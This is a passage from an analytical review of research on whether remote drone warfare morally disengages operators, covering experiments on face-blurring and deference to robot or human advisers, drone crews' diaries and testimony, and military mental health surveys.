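In the closest test of "photo shopping the war", *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions* (2023), Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues ran three online experiments with about 200 people in each. Participants divided two dollars between themselves and a partner who had no say, which economists call the Dictator Game. Sometimes they saw the partner's face, and sometimes software had blurred it into a grid of coloured squares. The first two experiments used photographs. In the third, the two people talked for 30 seconds on a video call, and a filter did the blurring in real time.

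In all three experiments, participants gave less to blurred partners, by about 14, 29 and 17 cents. Köbis and colleagues estimate that selfishness rose by roughly 15 percent on average. They attribute this to moral disengagement, meaning that people care less about a partner who seems less like a person.

The results of a second game, the Charity Game, do not fit this explanation well. Participants divided two dollars between their partner and the World Food Programme and could keep nothing themselves. If blurring the partner's face makes people care less about the partner, they should give the charity more. The blur made no significant difference in the first experiment. In the second, participants gave the charity more when the face was blurred, but in the third, which used live video, they gave it less. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a live conversation may make even a blurred partner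 matter more than an anonymous charity, but that does not explain why a blurred partner received more than a visible one. They admit they have no convincing explanation.

Blurring a face reliably made people more selfish, but this may be because it made keeping the money less embarrassing, not because they cared less about the other person. The Charity Game may be the better comparison for drone crews, who do not profit personally from a death, but its results are inconclusive. Participants also knew throughout what they were doing and that their partners were real people, so the blur's effect does not support the excuse of ignorance.

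### Advice from a robot that guesses

Royakkers and van Est feared that operators would follow a machine's judgment instead of their own. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested this with simulated drone flights. On each of 12 flights, participants saw eight grey aerial images of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each. Four images had a tick, meaning enemies, and four had a wavy line, meaning civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had.

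After participants had answered, a robot gave its opinion. It had told them beforehand that it could process such images but could make mistakes, and that the decision was theirs. It did not actually process the images, and it disagreed with participants half the time, whether or not they were right. After hearing the robot's opinion, participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction from a drone strike.

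When the robot disagreed with them, 135 students reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases, and their decision about the missile went against their first identification in 61.9 percent. The corresponding figures for 423 American adults online were 67.3 and 66.7 percent. The robot's disagreement lowered the students' accuracy from 72.1 to 53.8 percent and the online group's from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, which is worse than guessing. This can happen because the robot disagreed at random, so people whose first answers were usually right made more mistakes than corrections when they changed them.

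The robot changed people's answers whether or not it seemed human. Online participants reversed 67.9 percent of their identifications when an expressive humanoid disagreed, and 65.1 percent when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. They were also less willing to change an answer from ally to enemy than from enemy to ally. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be harder to talk into killing than out of it. If so, an ethical governor's warning would influence an operator more than its approval would.

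"Overtrust" is a somewhat harsh word for this behavior. Participants could not check their answers because the symbols had vanished, and nobody told them how often the robot was wrong. Those who gave in had initially been only about 50 percent confident on average, and it is not foolish to defer to a seemingly competent partner when one is unsure. The experiment is good evidence that people defer under these conditions, but weaker evidence for a moral buffer. Holbrook and colleagues report how confident participants were and how intelligent they thought the robot was, but not whether they felt less responsible.

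### Cadets and their advisers

Future officers may be harder to sway than civilians. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were of similar age and had also attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets changed their answers about 60 percent as often as the public. They changed them nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested, but whether the adviser was described as a human or a machine made no significant difference to them.

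Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Skill may also explain it. In practice rounds the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52 percent, barely better than chance, so the cadets had less reason to take advice. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Even so, the study is a reason not to generalize from untrained volunteers to crews. Kahn and colleagues also point out that people can trust a machine too little. Their example is the Vincennes, where, in their account, the ship's system correctly identified the airliner as civilian and the crew rejected its answer.

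*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied the kind of moral advice that Royakkers and van Est expected from an ethical governor. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced a hypothetical war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians would die. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. About 48 percent of the cadets changed their answer, and the proportion was almost the same for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again.

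The cadets were clearly open to influence, but the robot had no special influence on them. This weakens the objection that an operator who follows a governor's advice no longer chooses for himself, unless the same is true of an officer who listens to a military lawyer. But all the cadets received advice, and some might have changed their minds without it. They had also worked with their advisers for months but faced the dilemma only once, on paper. Real crews make such decisions repeatedly and see some of the results, which could make them more careful or more numb.

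A count of how often people follow bad advice also doesn't show whether they deserve blame for it. In the easier rounds of Kahn and colleagues' task, participants could check the advice by comparing the aircraft with a guide. In some of the harder rounds, the researchers had completely hidden one of the identifying features, so even careful participants couldn't have been sure whether the advice was right. Accepting a wrong recommendation would look the same in the data in both cases, but participants could have known better only in the first.

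## What drone crews report and what health surveys find

Drone crews' own accounts and medical records are more direct evidence than laboratory experiments of what the work does to people.

### Cameras that bring the target closer

One reply to the 2010 argument is that a drone's camera can reduce moral distance. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh developed this reply in *Drones, information technology, and distance* (2013), which appeared in the same journal as "The Cubicle Warrior". He responds to Singer, Sharkey and Grossman and does not cite Royakkers and van Est, but he starts from almost the same two conditions for responsibility, which he takes from Aristotle. He focuses on the knowledge condition, asking whether drone pilots know what they are doing.

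At first Coeckelbergh argues that they do not. Two people in a fist fight see and feel each other's pain, which makes it hard for either to kill. Weapons from the thrown stone to the bomber have removed more and more of this contact, and the drone seems to remove nearly all of it. Coeckelbergh draws on Emmanuel Levinas, who held that the face of a vulnerable person is itself a demand not to kill, and a dot on a screen has no face. He also draws on Martin Heidegger's idea that tools shape what we perceive. On this view, the operator sees a target from the start, rather than a human being with whom he then fails to sympathize.

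Coeckelbergh then revises this picture by looking at how crews spend their time. Killing is a small part of the job. Mostly they watch, sometimes following one person for days or even months, and they interpret what they see and make up stories about it. They notice that the people on the screen also have families and go to work in the morning, which Coeckelbergh calls "empathic bridging". The crew that bombed Hiroshima saw a flash and a cloud, whereas Colonel D. Scott Brenton, who flew Reapers, told a reporter that he saw parents with their children and "kids playing soccer". A CIA drone operator said he used to drop bombs without knowing whom he had hit, but now saw the bodies carried out and the women weeping.

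Coeckelbergh thinks such knowledge helps crews meet the knowledge condition and makes killing harder. This opposes step 5 of the 2010 argument, at least for targets a crew has watched for a long time. He admits that empathic bridging does not seem to stop operators from killing, that it is weaker than the empathy between people who fight hand to hand, and that the feelings may come only when the pilot is back home. He also acknowledges that his evidence is limited because it consists of press interviews. Several of the interviewees were serving officers, who had an obvious interest in showing that they took their work seriously.

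Bridging also takes time, and a crew called to help soldiers under fire may have only minutes. Even during long surveillance, a crew mostly gets to know the people it has orders to watch. It has no time to get to know a stranger who walks into view just before a strike, although he may have the strongest claim not to be killed.

### Forty-three diaries

For *Waging War from Remote Cubicles*, the business-school researchers Rauch and Ansari read the personal diaries of 43 people in the US Air Force's drone programme: 24 operators, 12 pilots, five technicians and two support staff. The diaries were more private than press interviews. The diarists kept them for their own reasons, some for six months and others for as long as 12 years. Rauch and Ansari also interviewed all 43 and observed daily work at a drone base for 125 hours.

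They describe the crews' relationship with the people on their screens as "distanciated intimacy": the crews were thousands of miles away but knew these people's lives in detail. One pilot had followed a family through a son's wedding, an aunt's burial and, after an American strike, the burials of several cousins. Another wrote that, apart from their clothes, the villagers he watched could have lived in the rural Midwest. The intimacy was one-way and not always respectful. On dull night shifts, one crew would fly over to check on the love life of a local they had nicknamed after Kim Kardashian.

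The diaries and interviews contain plenty of guilt. One diarist was "very ashamed" that the military counted any male over 12 as a combatant. Another wondered whether she could have killed the same person face to face. A third quit after a strike on a wedding. But there is also detachment. One person described the figures on the screen as "small creatures", and another was untroubled by the accidental deaths of people near an insurgent, asking who would choose to spend time with a Nazi or a murderer.

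Rauch and Ansari write that they observed no denials of responsibility, but some of their quotations look like denials. "It is the responsibility of others to make decisions who we target," one pilot told them, adding that he only carried out what others had decided. A diarist resolved months of doubt by concluding that questioning authority was not her job. Shifting responsibility to superiors is one of the mechanisms in Bandura's account of moral disengagement, but these people used it to ease a conscience that was already troubling them. It also doesn't depend on working through a screen, since soldiers of any kind can say that they were following orders.

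According to the paper's list of participants, 21 of the 43 coped with their mixed feelings by falling back on military duty, 15 found a new justification, such as protecting Afghan civilians, and seven treated the work as just a job and tried not to think about what it meant. Fourteen participants eventually left, including six of those seven. The seventh was a technician who repaired aircraft and took no part in the missions. One of the six said that he spent half his salary on alcohol, sedatives and other things to help him sleep. Deliberate detachment apparently did not protect these people for long, although all seven were new to the military and may have found it easier to leave than career soldiers did.

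The diaries also point to a kind of ignorance that has little to do with disengagement. Crews could know a man's daily routine without knowing why he was on a target list. Participants complained that they received "very little information", and one asked how he was supposed to know that the load under a sheet in a truck was a bomb and not part of the harvest. Heather Linebaugh, who worked in the American drone programme, said in 2013 that she and her colleagues constantly wondered whether they were looking at a weapon or a shovel because the video was so pixelated. These people knew that they were helping to kill, but not whether the killing was justified. This could give them a partial excuse, but a weaker one than Royakkers and van Est propose, because they were aware of their ignorance and could have asked questions or refused to continue.

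Rauch and Ansari recruited participants through referrals from other participants, so the 43 are not a representative sample. People who keep a diary and agree to share it are probably more reflective than their colleagues. The study is good evidence that guilt and intimacy occur in drone crews, but it cannot be used to estimate how common they are.

### Counting the people who fall ill

Health research covers many more people. Most of it concerns post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which someone who has experienced or witnessed a terrible event keeps reliving it, avoids reminders of it and stays on edge. Some researchers have searched medical records for diagnoses, while others have used questionnaires about symptoms.

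Jean Otto and Bryant Webber used medical records to compare all 709 drone pilots who served in the US Air Force between 2003 and 2011 with 5,256 pilots of manned aircraft, according to Psychiatric News' *Pilots Show Similar Mental Health Outcomes* (2013). They looked at 12 mental health outcomes, which included counselling for problems such as marital trouble as well as psychiatric diagnoses. About 58 of the drone pilots (one in 12) and 315 of the other pilots (one in 17) had at least one of these outcomes on record. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Otto and Webber found no significant difference in the rates.

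The Air Force researchers Wayne Chappelle and Kent McDonald found that 5 percent of 670 drone pilots had symptoms that put them at high risk of PTSD, compared with 1 percent of 751 pilots of manned aircraft. In a later survey of 1,084 Air Force drone operators, 4.3 percent reported a pattern of moderate to extreme PTSD symptoms. According to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2014), the rate in medical records was only about 1 percent. Among troops returning from deployment, the PTSD rate was 10 to 18 percent.

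Questionnaires show more illness than medical records partly because they include people who have not seen a doctor about their symptoms, or whose symptoms a doctor might not diagnose as PTSD. Pilots also have a strong reason to avoid a diagnosis, because Air Force pilots with a diagnosed mental disorder may not fly until they have recovered and obtained a waiver, which often takes three months to a year. They risk less by reporting symptoms in a survey, though they may understate them there too.

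The fear of losing permission to fly may also explain a difference within drone crews. Air Force medical records from October 2003 to June 2019 cover 2,687 drone pilots and 6,793 other crew members, mainly sensor operators and the coordinators who pass on intelligence. After adjustment for age, sex, race and number of deployments, drone pilots were diagnosed with mental and behavioural problems at less than half the rate of Air Force personnel in other occupations. The other crew members had about the same overall rate as those personnel, but their rate of PTSD was 32 percent higher. Pilots and sensor operators often watch the same strike, so the video is unlikely to affect only one of them. The Air Force selects pilots more strictly, and pilots have more reason to hide their symptoms.

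The strongest evidence that drone operators suffer less than other troops comes from the US Army. Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, studied the records of 678,548 enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014, including 2,856 who had operated drones. Doctors diagnosed PTSD in 93 of the operators, or 3.26 percent, and in 6.87 percent of the other soldiers. Part of the gap arose because the operators were younger and had served for less time, but their risk was still 34 percent lower after adjusting for these and other differences.

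Nelson and colleagues consider it plausible that operators grow used to what they see, as video game players might. They also suggest that the Army may select more resilient people for the job or that operators may hide their symptoms. Operators were 35 percent less likely to have taken a PTSD screening questionnaire, and those who took it scored about the same as other soldiers once the researchers adjusted for other differences. This fits the idea that some cases went unnoticed, though only 178 operators took the questionnaire. The comparison group also included soldiers who had fought on the ground in Iraq and Afghanistan, so operators could be less prone to PTSD simply because they were in less danger, however strongly they felt about the people they watched. And because many Army operators only carry out surveillance, the study provides little evidence about the effects of killing.

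A small Israeli study also found little illness. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) reports questionnaire results from 41 drone operators, about 32 of whom had viewed battlefield scenes. Average scores for depression and anxiety were well below the levels that would suggest a diagnosis. But the average can be low even if a few people are very unwell, and 5 percent of 41 operators is only about two people.

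Reviews of this research do not agree either. Army Times (2026) cites a 2023 review which concluded that drone crews generally have more psychiatric symptoms than the crews of manned aircraft. Xue, Sun and colleagues, from Chinese military hospitals, write in their review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (2026) that operators who carry out strikes feel more guilt and shame than those who only carry out surveillance. This is plausible and would matter a good deal for the 2010 argument, but the review is unreliable. Its sources for the difference include a study by Nelson and colleagues that did not compare the two roles. It also gives that study's PTSD rate as 8.2 percent, when the actual figure was 3.26 percent. The reviewers may have confused it with Otto and Webber's study, in which 8.2 percent of drone pilots had any mental health outcome.

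PTSD is a poor measure of moral engagement, because a soldier can develop it after an explosion that was nobody's fault, and an operator can feel deep guilt about a strike without having it. Moral injury would be a better measure. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the final draft of the annual American defence bill instructed the Pentagon to study moral injury, along with PTSD, depression and burnout, among drone operators and analysts. Such a study could be more informative than another count of PTSD cases, particularly if it separates people who have taken part in strikes from those who have not.

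### Guilt and the moment of decision

Operators' distress counts against the claim that they are morally disengaged only if it is about the killing itself, since an exhausted operator may still be indifferent to the people on his screen. Much of the distress may have other causes. Air Force researchers link it to long hours and changing shifts, and medical records show a 32 percent higher rate of sleep disorders among drone pilots than among personnel in other occupations. Several of Rauch and Ansari's participants found it hardest to go straight from a combat mission to a birthday party or an argument about the trash.

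Even when operators feel guilt, it may come too late to affect the decision. Rauch and Ansari quote the crew transcript from a February 2010 strike in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, in which missiles hit three vehicles, killing 23 civilians and injuring 12. A drone crew had tracked the vehicles for hours. During the operation, the sensor operator said, "more dudes, more chances". After the strike, the crew saw children and people who appeared to be women, and the same operator said, "I personally wouldn't be comfortable shooting at these people."

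The transcript is valuable because it records what the crew said at the time, not what they remembered later. It partly supports Royakkers and van Est, because the operator seems to have shown concern for the people on the ground only after the missiles hit. It also shows that hours of surveillance do not guarantee empathic bridging. But the operator was looking at the same screen before and after the strike, while his belief about whom he was seeing had changed. His earlier attitude therefore probably came more from believing that they were enemy fighters than from watching them on a screen. Whether he was to blame for that belief depends on how carefully he and the others had checked it.

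Other crew members report strong feelings at the moment of firing. One pilot wrote in his diary that his heart pounded as he released the trigger, with joy at the thought that he might be doing good and horror at the thought that he might have the wrong person. Matt Martin, a former Predator pilot, recalls in his memoir that he had already launched a missile when he noticed two boys on one bicycle near the target. He immediately recognized them as children like himself, and remembered carrying his own sister on his handlebars. The missile killed both boys. If Martin has an excuse, it is that he had not seen them when he fired, which could also happen to a pilot in a cockpit.

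These cases suggest that reactions differ between operators and may differ for the same operator from one strike to the next. If a survey finds distress in 5 percent of crews, the other 95 percent could be disengaged, well adjusted, convinced that their targets deserved to die, or unwilling to admit to symptoms.

Delayed guilt also raises a problem for the 2010 argument that its defenders cannot solve by pointing out that the guilt comes after the strike. Crews usually keep watching after a strike to assess the damage, and someone who has seen bodies carried out of a house knows from then on what his missiles do. Even if he fired the first one as though he were playing a game, he cannot claim the same ignorance when he fires the tenth. Royakkers and van Est could answer that what he knows at home is not vivid to him at the console, but he would still know what the missile does and would only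 be numb to it.
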